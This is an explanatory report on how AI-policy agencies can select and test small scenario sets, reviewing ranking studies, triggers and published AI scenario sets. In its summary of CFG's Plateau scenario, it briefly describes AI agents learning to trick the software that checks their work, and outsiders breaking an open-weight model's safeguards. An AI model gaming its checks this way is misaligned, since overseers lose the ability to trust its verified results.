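| 5, 18, 40 (smallest distance, with its own weights) | 36.7 | 44.4 | 63.3 | C, B, A | 14% | 0.33 |

The structure medians keep the order. Replacing year 9 with year 6 moves the average arrival date by only one year, but it halves plan B's score and drops the plan from first place to last, because the institution takes eight years to build. The distance-based set also moves year 9 earlier, though less visibly, by counting the 9-year forecast under year 5. This lowers plan B's score by 11 points, enough to put it behind plan C. The set also counts years 2 and 3 under year 5, by which time plan C has started to work. This adds 11 points to plan C's score, which would have reversed the order on its own.

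The distance-based set has the smallest error in its scores of the three reduced sets, but it leads to the wrong plan. An agency that compared only these errors would have preferred it to the structure medians.

The rank correlation also has limits. It falls by the same amount whether the two worst plans or the two best are swapped, and whether their scores are nearly tied or far apart. The agency should therefore also check how the reduced set's top plan scores on the full ensemble. Both faulty sets choose plan C, which scores 52.2 there, only 3.3 points less than plan B. The order C, A, B is more dangerous than that small loss suggests, because if plan C turned out to be unaffordable, the agency would choose plan A over plan B and lose 18.9 points.

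The test also has to use the same measure the agency will use to choose a plan. The set 3, 6 and 25 gives the same largest regrets as all nine forecasts, 80 for plan A and 50 each for plans B and C. The distance-based set lowers plan C's largest regret from 50 to 20 because it leaves out years 2, 3 and 9, the three cases in which plan C falls 50 points short of the best plan.

### Evidence from a lake and a river

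McPhail and colleagues applied both comparisons to the lake problem, the exercise in which a town decides how much phosphorus to release. They judged each of 4,611 pollution plans by the highest phosphorus level, the share of time the lake stayed below its critical threshold, and the economic benefit. They then drew 18,000 scenarios in 300 sets of 20 to 100. Some sets covered the ranges of the five uncertain inputs evenly, some clustered around four widely separated futures, and the rest ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. They calculated nearly 46 million robustness values using eleven measures, including the worst case, the average and the share of acceptable results.

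Switching from one kind of scenario set to another generally changed the plans' scores by more than 10 per cent, but in most cases it barely changed how the plans ranked. The number of scenarios in a set had little effect on either. Scores for economic benefit, which varies smoothly with conditions, were steadier than scores for phosphorus and reliability, which jump when the lake passes its tipping point.

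The exceptions were best-case reliability and measures of how lopsided or peaked a plan's results are, which sometimes gave quite different orders. For best-case reliability, this is because nearly every plan reaches 100 per cent in its best scenario, so almost all of them tie, and τ falls sharply if a few drop to 99 per cent.

The lake result is reassuring for someone choosing between 40 scenarios and 100, but much less so for an agency with four, since the smallest set tested had 20. Every set also came from a single model with the same input ranges, so the study didn't test the effect of leaving out a rival model structure. Conditions that are good for the lake also tend to help all the plans, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, whereas an early arrival of AI ruins plan B and gives plan A its best result. McPhail and colleagues expect their specific results to hold only for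 the lake case.

Bonham (2023), in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, tested how small an ensemble of scenarios can be before it ranks policies in the wrong order. The study used Lake Mead, a large US reservoir, where an earlier analysis had taken two months of continuous computing. Bonham ranked 463 policies for cutting water deliveries on 500 scenarios of river flow, demand and starting water levels. He then drew 30 smaller ensembles at each of nine sizes, from 50 to 450 scenarios, and ranked the policies again on each.

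Bonham called a ranking accurate if its tau-b with the full ranking was at least 0.975. In his examples at that level, the smaller ensemble had the same ten best policies, each within three positions of its place in the full ranking. The number of scenarios needed to reach that level depended heavily on what he measured.

| Result | Scenarios needed when counting acceptable outcomes | Scenarios needed when measuring regret |
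|---|---|---|
| Largest shortage in any year | 50 | More than 450 |
| Share of months with Lake Mead too low | 250 | 400 |
| Longest run of years with shortages | 300 | 400 |

The figures of 50 and 250 each exclude one outlying ensemble. For regret over the largest shortage, only about a quarter of the 450-scenario ensembles met the standard. Bonham's regret measure takes the 90th percentile of the gap between a policy and the best alternative, so in an ensemble of 50 it depends on the worst five or six scenarios. That probably explains why the regret measure needs so many more scenarios.

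These figures may overstate the accuracy of the larger ensembles, because Bonham treats the ranking on all 500 scenarios as correct and draws the smaller ensembles from those same 500. An ensemble of 450 therefore contains nine tenths of the set it is compared with. For people with slow models, Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) report that measures of how well the scenarios fill the space of uncertain inputs can predict ranking accuracy without further model runs. Federal planning for the Colorado River already uses the general approach of testing options across many scenarios. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) judges options for running the reservoirs after 2026 by how often they meet their goals and by the river conditions in which they fail.

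The agency can run Bonham's experiment on its own list and check every possible subset, since there are only a few hundred. Each subset here weights its forecasts equally.

| Forecasts kept | Share of subsets that rank the plans B, C, A |
|---|---|
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 | 67% |
| 8 | 89% |

Three forecasts picked at random would thus give the wrong order more often than the right one. Removing just one forecast, year 9, also changes the winner, although it looked like the safest to drop because no plan fails in it. Without it, plan C averages 52.5 and plan B 50. Moving its probability to year 13 only produces a tie at 55.6. Year 9 matters because plan B beats plan C by 50 points there, and a search for failures misses differences between plans that both succeed.

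### When a wider range changes the choice

The choice of scenarios also determines how wide a range of futures the plans are tested against. In 2012 Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau published an experiment on airport planning that compared a static plan with an adaptive one. According to McPhail and colleagues, the static plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better when they covered a wide one. They also cite a later study by Phadnis on decision-making in competing businesses, which also found that the best approach depended on the width of the range.

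In an earlier version of the airport experiment, *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) modelled the two plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport over thirty years. The static plan opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to smaller airports, whatever happens to demand. The adaptive plan prepares both steps but takes them only if traffic or noise passes a stated level. The researchers ran each plan 2,000 times, combining 40 sets of assumptions with 50 random paths for demand.

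The adaptive plan had a narrower spread of results on most measures. The area exposed to heavy noise after thirty years ranged from 6.7 to 37.8 square kilometres, against 2.4 to 44.2 under the static plan. The adaptive plan achieved this by turning traffic away, leaving about 948,000 flights unserved in its worst run, compared with 540,000 for the static plan. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the static plan, since real officials would amend it when events went against it, and Kwakkel and colleagues concede that their model leaves this out. The model also leaves out costs. Yzer, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic adaptive policies*, later compared costs and benefits for a Schiphol case and again found that the adaptive approach did better, though they call this a first indication.

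The static plan does better in a narrow range because a flexible plan gives up some performance to stay adaptable, which is wasted if the future turns out much as expected. The agency's plans follow the same pattern. If it kept only the forecasts of 9, 13 and 18 years, plan B would average 100 and the staged plan C 70. Across all nine forecasts, plan B's average lead is only 3.3 points, and plan C fails in fewer cases. An agency that drops the early and late forecasts as outliers therefore makes itself much more likely to choose the large institution, perhaps without noticing.

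### How people respond to scenarios

The tests so far assume that officials will use the scores correctly, but experimental evidence on whether they do is limited.

Parker and colleagues ran two experiments on how users prefer to have scenarios from scenario discovery described, and also interviewed experts. Users liked the accuracy and simplicity gained by merging several model inputs into one, but mainly when the merged inputs were similar in meaning. This counts against slanted rules that combine unlike inputs. In the interviews, experts found scenarios from ordinary discussion easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived scenarios held more relevant information and were better for weighing trade-offs and choosing. These findings cover what people liked or thought useful, and people may prefer a format that does not improve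 their decisions.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, looked at choices instead, asking participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty. One group worked with scenarios and the other with forecasts. Both explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of conditions, apparently because it paid more attention to the worst futures. This is the most direct support for giving officials scenarios at all, although participants in an exercise don't face the budget and career pressures that affect real recommendations.

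Vivid detail can also distort judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, which includes it, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent and the first group's was 0.14 per cent.

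A planning scenario is this kind of story. If the agency describes year 3 with a stolen model and a cabinet crisis, and year 18 in two dull paragraphs, officials will probably think year 3 is more likely than they did before. The agency can limit this effect by asking officials for probabilities before they read the stories, and by giving each scenario about the same length and number of events. It could also ask one group of staff to rank the plans from the stories and another to rank them from the table of scores. The rank correlation between the two groups would show how much the stories had changed the ranking.

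### Triggers and the time a response takes

Even a set that passes every test will go out of date. The agency therefore needs triggers, which are observable events it chooses in advance as grounds for revising the plan or the scenario set. In the Schiphol experiment, Kwakkel and colleagues matched the size of the response to the size of the change. If the area affected by noise grows by 20 per cent, the airport limits its flights. At 50 per cent it limits them further, and at 75 per cent it reassesses the entire plan.

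Their runway trigger shows why timing matters. Construction starts when traffic exceeds 450,000 flights a year, and the runway opens five years later. The plan calls for a complete reassessment above 510,000 flights, so traffic can grow by 13 per cent during construction, or about 2.5 per cent a year. If it grows faster, the runway will open too late, so the plan also includes moving flights to other airports.

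An agency can set its own triggers by working backwards:

latest useful date for a trigger = date of arrival − time to notice − time to decide − time to act.

Plan B takes eight years to put in place. No trigger can start it in time for an arrival in year 5, and a trigger that fires in year 2 helps only if arrival comes in year 10 or later. The agency therefore has to decide on plan B before the evidence is available, and can use triggers only to continue it, cut it back or add something faster. Plan A works immediately, so the agency can wait for a trigger before starting it, as long as it has already drafted the measures and has the legal power to use them.

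A good trigger is also much more likely under one model structure than under the others. An event that is likely under every structure is no reason to change the set, even if it is impressive news.

### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI either completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

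The first trigger is hard to measure with existing tests, because two working weeks are 80 hours and METR's suite has no task longer than 30. The trigger also doesn't specify how often AI must succeed. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon reaches 80 hours after about 11 months and the 80 per cent horizon after about 25, if both double every four months. AI must also do the work "on its own". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI had still needed human intervention, so on that evidence the trigger had not been met.

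The second is closer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Extending that rise in a straight line from 1 per cent gives 50 per cent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is more usual for a share that starts near zero, gives 50 per cent in October 2026. Two data points are too few to fit either curve reliably, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People also supervised the work, so "leads" may not mean "substantially automated".

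METR's estimates allow a rough cross-check. If AI fully took over a share s of the work and the rest were unchanged, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). The speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive for Anthropic would then imply a share of 41 per cent, and the range from 1.24 to 2.6 would imply shares between 19 and 62 per cent. The trigger may therefore be close enough that officials will disagree about whether it has been met. The agency should decide in advance whose figures to use and whether meeting the trigger at one company is enough.

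The two triggers also differ in how well they distinguish between the agency's model structures. Multiweek projects are likely to arrive soon under both the accelerating and the steady structure. They could arrive even if present methods stall, as long as the stall comes at tasks of about a month. Automated research is a better sign of acceleration, although an agency should also watch the pace of progress.

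Both events point towards earlier arrival, so if the agency tracks only these, it can only revise its scenarios towards earlier dates. It should add at least one event that points towards later arrival, such as a year in which the time horizon fails to double.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance when the moment comes. The review's own list of indicators illustrates the problem. Early in 2026 it named FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a test on which leading models remained well below experts. By September Epoch AI had declared its hardest tier saturated,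 as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Their caution is sensible for large policies, but it can become an excuse for ignoring every signal. A workable compromise is a trigger that requires the agency to finish a review within, say, 60 days and authorises a few cheap, reversible steps in the meantime. Runways are different because anyone can count flights, and the airport's operator knows what it will do when there are too many.

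### What a fired trigger changes

Suppose the agency estimates the probability that AI will be doing more than half of AI research within a year at 80 per cent if progress accelerates, 40 per cent if it follows the steady trend and 10 per cent if AI needs a new method. These numbers are invented, like the forecasts. The agency starts with equal weights on the three structures. If the trigger occurs within the year, the updating rule from Bayesian model averaging changes the weights to 62, 31 and 8 per cent. If it doesn't, they become 12, 35 and 53 per cent.

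The agency can carry these weights over to its set of four scenarios, provided it has recorded which structures each one stands for.

| | Now | Trigger fires | Year ends without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on year 3 | 22% | 41% | 8% |
| Weight on year 5 | 22% | 31% | 16% |
| Weight on year 9 | 11% | 10% | 12% |
| Weight on year 18 | 44% | 18% | 65% |
| Plan A, expected score | 36.7 | 44.6 | 30.6 |
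| Plan B | 55.6 | 28.2 | 76.5 |
| Plan C | 52.2 | 34.9 | 65.5 |

When the trigger fires, the order of the plans reverses from B, C, A to A, C, B, so the event is worth watching. The same calculation for multiweek projects, with probabilities of 90, 90 and 70 per cent, leaves plan B ahead of plan C by 52 points to 50. The agency might still want to know about such projects, but they would not change its choice among these plans.

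The agency may need to change the scenarios as well as the weights. With 41 per cent of the probability on a single early scenario, it has good reason to split that scenario into years 2 and 3. Plans A, B and C score the same in both years, but the split matters for the revised plan B, which fails only in year 2. With the new weights, the revised plan averages 40.3, close behind plan A. To make room, the agency could merge years 9 and 18 into one late scenario, but it should rerun the rank test first, because the gap between plans B and C is quite different in those two years.

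The last column of the table depends on a review date, because nothing signals that an event has failed to happen. An agency that reviews its scenarios only when a trigger fires will keep its early scenarios for too long. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments are too slow if transformative capabilities could emerge in the late 2020s. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. A reasonable schedule would be a short check every quarter and a full revision every year, with an extra revision whenever a trigger fires.

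A review also has to account for the time that has already passed. If three years pass without arrival, the forecasts of 2 and 3 years are ruled out. Plan B then averages 71 points over the remaining seven forecasts if the agency began it at the outset. If the agency waited those three years before starting, the average is 57, because the institution will not be ready until year 11, too late for the 9-year forecast.

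## How published AI scenario sets were made

An agency short of time could borrow scenarios instead of selecting its own. Several institutions have published scenario sets on the future of AI, written by people who know the field better than most planning staff do. None of them includes a scored list like the agency's nine forecasts, so the agency cannot repeat its tests of scores and rankings on them. It can still find out what the writers started from, how they chose their scenarios, and which accounts of AI progress they kept.

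### RAND's archetypes

Sarma and colleagues started from published forecasts: expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trends in measured performance. They also counted the spending of large technology companies as an implicit forecast. They grouped forecasters by their views of how technological change works instead of averaging the dates. This gave three archetypes, one of which they split in two.

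| Archetype | Main belief | Implied date | RAND's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present methods are enough, given more computing power and AI help with research | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Present methods need targeted innovations | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily |
| Paradigm shift advocates, skeptical end | Deep learning will reach fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI and avoid the costs of overpreparing |
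| Economic skeptics | Capability may come early, but the economy will change slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Let labour policy react to observed effects |

The economic skeptics differ from the other two archetypes on the speed of diffusion, so an economic skeptic can agree with a scaling maximalist about when AGI will arrive. Because the archetypes overlap, an agency can't divide 100 per cent of its belief among the three. Suppose an official sees a 50 per cent chance that present methods produce AGI by 2032, and a 60 per cent chance of slow diffusion if they do. The official then puts 30 per cent on futures that fit both the scaling maximalists and the economic skeptics. It would be clearer to treat the date of capability and the speed of diffusion as separate uncertainties.

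RAND gives no probabilities for the archetypes and does not score plans against them. Instead, it argues that technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having whichever group is right. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on AGI coming soon, while the case for waiting to see how jobs change depends on it coming late.

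This sorting would not settle the agency's choice. Counting from 2026, the scaling maximalists' dates run from about year 2 to year 6. Plan C, the staged programme, fails in years 2 and 3 and succeeds in years 5 and 6. If the agency wrote only one scenario for this archetype, plan C's success would depend on which year it picked.

### Sets built from combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with factors that might shape AI's future rather than forecasts. Between August 2024 and April 2025, its team identified 25 factors that could change major decisions, although its published lists name only 22. It removed those it considered mainly causes or mainly effects of other factors, which left nine. It then turned each one into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved when AI agents can speed up the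 whole research process at least threefold.

Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. CFG reduced them by morphological analysis, looking at pairs and triplets of answers and discarding those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One of the four discarded combinations it lists is an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because CFG thinks governments would not treat AI as a security priority without very rapid gains. Another is powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. CFG considers this plausible, but left it out because misuse matters more to policy and the set had to stay manageable.

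The four exclusions reduce the 512 sets of answers to 210. CFG therefore relied on its own judgement of which futures were alike and which were essential to get from 210 to about ten. Even the exclusions are hard to reproduce, because the values printed for open-weight models describe weak guardrails against misuse, while the explanation rules out the opposite case.

CFG then asked 20 experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, for comments. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long rivalry without war, and CFG kept both endings. It also revised the ending of its take-off scenario after Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models.

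CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in whether using AI to do AI research produces rapid progress, and in whether one actor or several control development. CFG also gives each scenario a growth rate for the computing power used in the largest training runs, from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off, before a gradual slowdown. CFG chose these rates to fit the stories, so the rates aren't evidence for the stories.

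Only one of the two endings of the "Plateau" scenario is really a stall, so an agency that wants a stall scenario can't rely on the title alone. In the scenario, developers run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that checks their work. In the stall ending, a huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains and investors leave, but people still use AI widely in 2029. In the other, the same run succeeds, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model, and outsiders break its safeguards, which sets off a wave of cyberattacks.

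The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a reduction that is easier to follow. For its original set in 2023, the office drew on more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties with two extremes each, which makes 32 combinations. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

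Voting on scenarios individually does not guarantee a diverse set, because the five most popular may be similar. But the count at each stage is public, and the office could test a policy on the eight combinations that lost the vote to see whether leaving them out mattered.

The 2026 edition separates job losses from adoption, which brings the number of uncertainties to six, and rewrites all the scenarios. AI progress slows in two of the five, continues in two and takes off in one, so the set offers three cases for capability. The office deliberately does not estimate likelihoods, but an official who treated all five scenarios as equally likely would give take-off a 20 per cent chance and slower progress 40 per cent. The office added a scenario called Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities, which is a reasonable aim for a discussion document but is unrelated to how well the set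 covers the possible futures.

The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test policies against them. Unlike the other institutions, the Government Office for Science can report that departments have used the earlier set in this way.

### Sets built on the pace of progress

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities develop differently from the rest. In one variant, for example, AI becomes capable only in the digital world. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and revised the scenarios after comments from an OECD expert group.

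They also give simple rules for the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. If progress stalls, the length levels off at twice its starting value. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster.

These rules make the scenarios unusually easy to check, and the stalled one is already out of date. It assumes that AI systems will be able to complete four-hour software tasks in mid-2030. When the paper appeared in February 2026, with evidence up to the previous October, METR's estimate for the leading system was already about 12 hours, or just over seven on private tasks alone. Progress could still stall, but a planner would have to start the scenario from today's level.

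The accelerating rule has a different problem. If the first doubling takes seven months, the long-run figure the paper cites, the task length becomes infinite after 70 months. Counting from October 2025, that is August 2031, just after the scenario ends.

A set that describes AI in 2030 also has a different purpose from a timeline forecast, which estimates when AI will arrive. The end of 2030 is about four years away, and seven of the agency's nine forecasts put arrival later than that. A description of 2030 may be the same whether arrival comes in year 9 or year 40, but plan A succeeds in the first case and fails in the second. The agency would have to extend each scenario by at least a decade before using it to choose among its plans.

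The OECD scenarios also combine different causes of the same outcome. Hobbs and colleagues say progress might stall because present methods reach their limits, investment collapses or policy holds development back. AI might look much the same in 2030 in all three cases. But new investors or a new government could restart progress fairly quickly, while nobody can plan when a new method will be invented.

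Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they think the uncertainty is too great. They report that the experts generally expected AI in 2030 to match the slowed or continued scenario, but considered a much wider range of outcomes plausible. Readers will probably take this as a rough ranking. A published range of probabilities, however wide, would have let readers check whether their decisions depended on those probabilities.

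In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow case AI is a useful assistant, and in the rapid case it outperforms leading people in fields such as software and research. The institute asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. On average, they expected about 28 per cent to choose the slow case and 23 per cent the rapid case, which leaves about half for the moderate case.

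These shares are not quite probabilities of the three futures. One expert might answer 23 per cent because she sees a 23 per cent chance that everyone will agree progress was rapid. Another might give the same answer while certain that progress will be moderate, because he expects 23 per cent of his colleagues to call it rapid. The agency can use the numbers as rough starting weights if it also tries others. Because panel members have to choose one of three descriptions, a complete stall would count as slow progress.

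To explore how AI might affect wages, the economist Anton Korinek set out three cases in the International Monetary Fund's magazine in December 2023: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. He and Donghyun Suh developed the underlying model, which treats work as tasks of varying complexity and assumes that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. In the model, if the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, some work always remains for people and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

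Korinek's set therefore has one case in which AI never takes over all human work, a possibility that the agency had to add to its own list by hand. The two AGI cases share a mechanism and differ only in the time to full automation. The set thus needs only three scenarios to cover a disagreement about structure, as an economist would define it. None of the three includes the view that present AI methods will stall for 30 years and then give way to better ones.

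### One path in detail

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three coauthors, instead describes one detailed path that splits near the end into a race and a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the scaling maximalists' position.

The authors started from the present and wrote one period after another, without aiming for a particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They justified the detail partly by arguing that writing out a whole course of events raises questions that are easy to miss in a general argument. They compared the work to military exercises about a war over Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. Specific claims also let people check the scenario later, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded its predictions for 2025.

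The AI Futures Project later extended the argument from forecasts to policies. It proposed that anyone recommending an AI policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better, a test it called "scenario scrutiny." If the writer has to assume that a rival government suddenly becomes cooperative, or that officials notice a danger months before anyone could, the policy has a weakness that an abstract argument might have hidden.

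Scenario scrutiny can reveal problems that a table of scores doesn't show. The agency's plan B scores 100 if AI arrives in year 9, one year after the new institution opens. Writing out that year would force someone to explain how the institution hired AI specialists while every company was competing for them. But the writer chooses which future to describe, and someone who likes a policy can usually find one in which it works. To guard against this, the agency could use scenario discovery to find the dates at which a plan is weakest, then write its detailed stories about those dates.

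The main objection to *AI 2027* is that many readers took an illustration for a forecast, which the title encouraged. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2027 when writing began but had moved to 2028 by publication, and his coauthors generally expected it later. Even Sarma and colleagues describe his forecast as moving from about 2027 to about 2030. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post clarifying how its forecasts had changed since the scenario.

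*AI 2027* explained its uncertainty in notes and supplements, so readers who missed it are partly to blame. Still, a single story with specific dates gives readers nothing to compare it with. A government using *AI 2027* would do better to read it alongside at least one equally careful scenario in which advanced AI arrives later.

### Rule or judgement

| Set | Starting material | How the authors chose | Accounts of progress kept | Probabilities | Plan tested |
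|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues, three archetypes | Published forecasts and arguments | Grouping by judgement | Scaling, new methods, slow diffusion | None | None scored |
| CFG, five scenarios with ten endings | 25 factors, then 512 combinations | Some stated exclusions, then judgement | Stall, gradual and rapid progress | Considered and rejected | None |
| Government Office for Science, five scenarios | 32 combinations for the 2023 set | Consistency checks and an expert vote, later revised | Slower, continued and accelerated progress | Outside the scope | Departments report using the 2023 set |
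| Hobbs and colleagues, four scenarios | Research, interviews and trends | Division by pace | Stall, slower, continued and accelerated progress | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, three cases | Descriptions written for a survey | Division by pace | Slow, moderate and rapid progress | Expected shares of the panel | None |
| Korinek, three cases | An economic model | Limit on task complexity, then date of AGI | No AGI, AGI in 20 years, AGI in 5 | No full set | None; compares output and wages |
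| *AI 2027*, one path with two endings | Forecasts, exercises and expert comments | Step-by-step writing | AI accelerates AI research | Separate forecasts by the authors | None |

The groups chose their scenarios mostly by judgement. The Government Office for Science came closest to using a stated rule, and CFG published some of its exclusions. Hobbs and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute each divided a single scale into a few steps. This method is clear, but it does not involve searching a larger ensemble. None of the groups measured how much of an ensemble their scenarios represented, how far apart the scenarios were, or whether plans would rank the same under them as under the full ensemble.

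CFG says that foresight for technology policy has no standard framework, and it presents its method as a record of what it did, not as a procedure for others to copy. This is a fair defence, since a formula applied to a poor list of factors would not have produced a better set. Random scenarios did about as well in the lake experiment, which is another reason not to assume that a rule is always better.

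When a reduction relies on judgement, outsiders can't tell what it removed. CFG could reduce this problem without changing its method by publishing the combinations it rejected at each stage, with a brief explanation for each. An agency could then pick ten of them at random and check whether its preferred plan still did well.

Several of the sets also share contributors. Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*, also commented on the CFG scenarios and the RAND review. Hobbs and Docherty, who led the OECD paper, gave CFG individual comments. CFG also generally used the computing-power estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. If three of these sets contain a similar story about AI taking over AI research, an agency should not count that as three independent judgements that the story is worth including.

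### What the sets leave out

All of these scenario sets except *AI 2027* include some version of slow progress. *AI 2027* has a slowdown, but it is deliberate and comes after very fast progress. Stalled progress appears less consistently. CFG and the OECD describe it in full, and Korinek's business-as-usual case allows for it.

Sarma and colleagues mention a lasting stagnation, which they think could follow from a technical plateau, tight credit, public backlash or regulation. They do not develop it because questions about AGI timelines would then matter less, and research on innovation policy and technological cycles would become more relevant. Leaving it out makes sense in a review of AGI forecasting, but an agency that borrows the archetypes as planning scenarios would lack the scenario in which expensive preparations for AGI would look most wasteful.

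The Government Office for Science's capability scale excludes a stall, because even its lowest score stands for AI substantially better than today's. In both of the office's slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The office argues that even after a sharp slowdown, companies would find new ways to integrate existing systems and turn them into products. That would probably make AI more useful, but it would not make the models themselves more capable, so a department whose plan depends on capability should add a stall scenario itself.

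Discontinuous progress has the weakest coverage. CFG considered including discontinuous take-off as a factor but dropped it, because it thought such a take-off would mainly raise the chance of misaligned AI, which another factor already covered. CFG defined discontinuous take-off as a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in less than a month. Dropping the factor overlooks the loss of time to respond. The jump begins about where RAND's trigger for automated AI research would be met, so a 60-day agency review started at that point would still be under way when superintelligence arrived.

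The OECD's accelerating scenario is fast but smooth, because its rule shortens each doubling by the same proportion. Hobbs and colleagues say that their scenarios are not exhaustive and that other sequences are possible, such as rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. The reverse sequence is a long stall and then a sudden breakthrough, which a planner would miss by reading "slow" as "gradual". The Government Office for Science's outlook to 2040 mentions it only in passing, warning that slow progress might leave institutions unprepared for a later surprise.

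Apart from RAND's, the scenario sets also largely omit very capable AI that spreads slowly through the economy. CFG removed rapid uptake from its core factors because it considered uptake mainly a result of capability and other conditions. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, but acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access might prevent this. Both choices limit the number of scenarios, but they link capability and adoption, which the economic skeptics would separate. A labour department using either set could prepare for weak AI with few job losses and strong AI with many, yet have no plan for a decade in which AI can do most office work but most offices have not adopted it.
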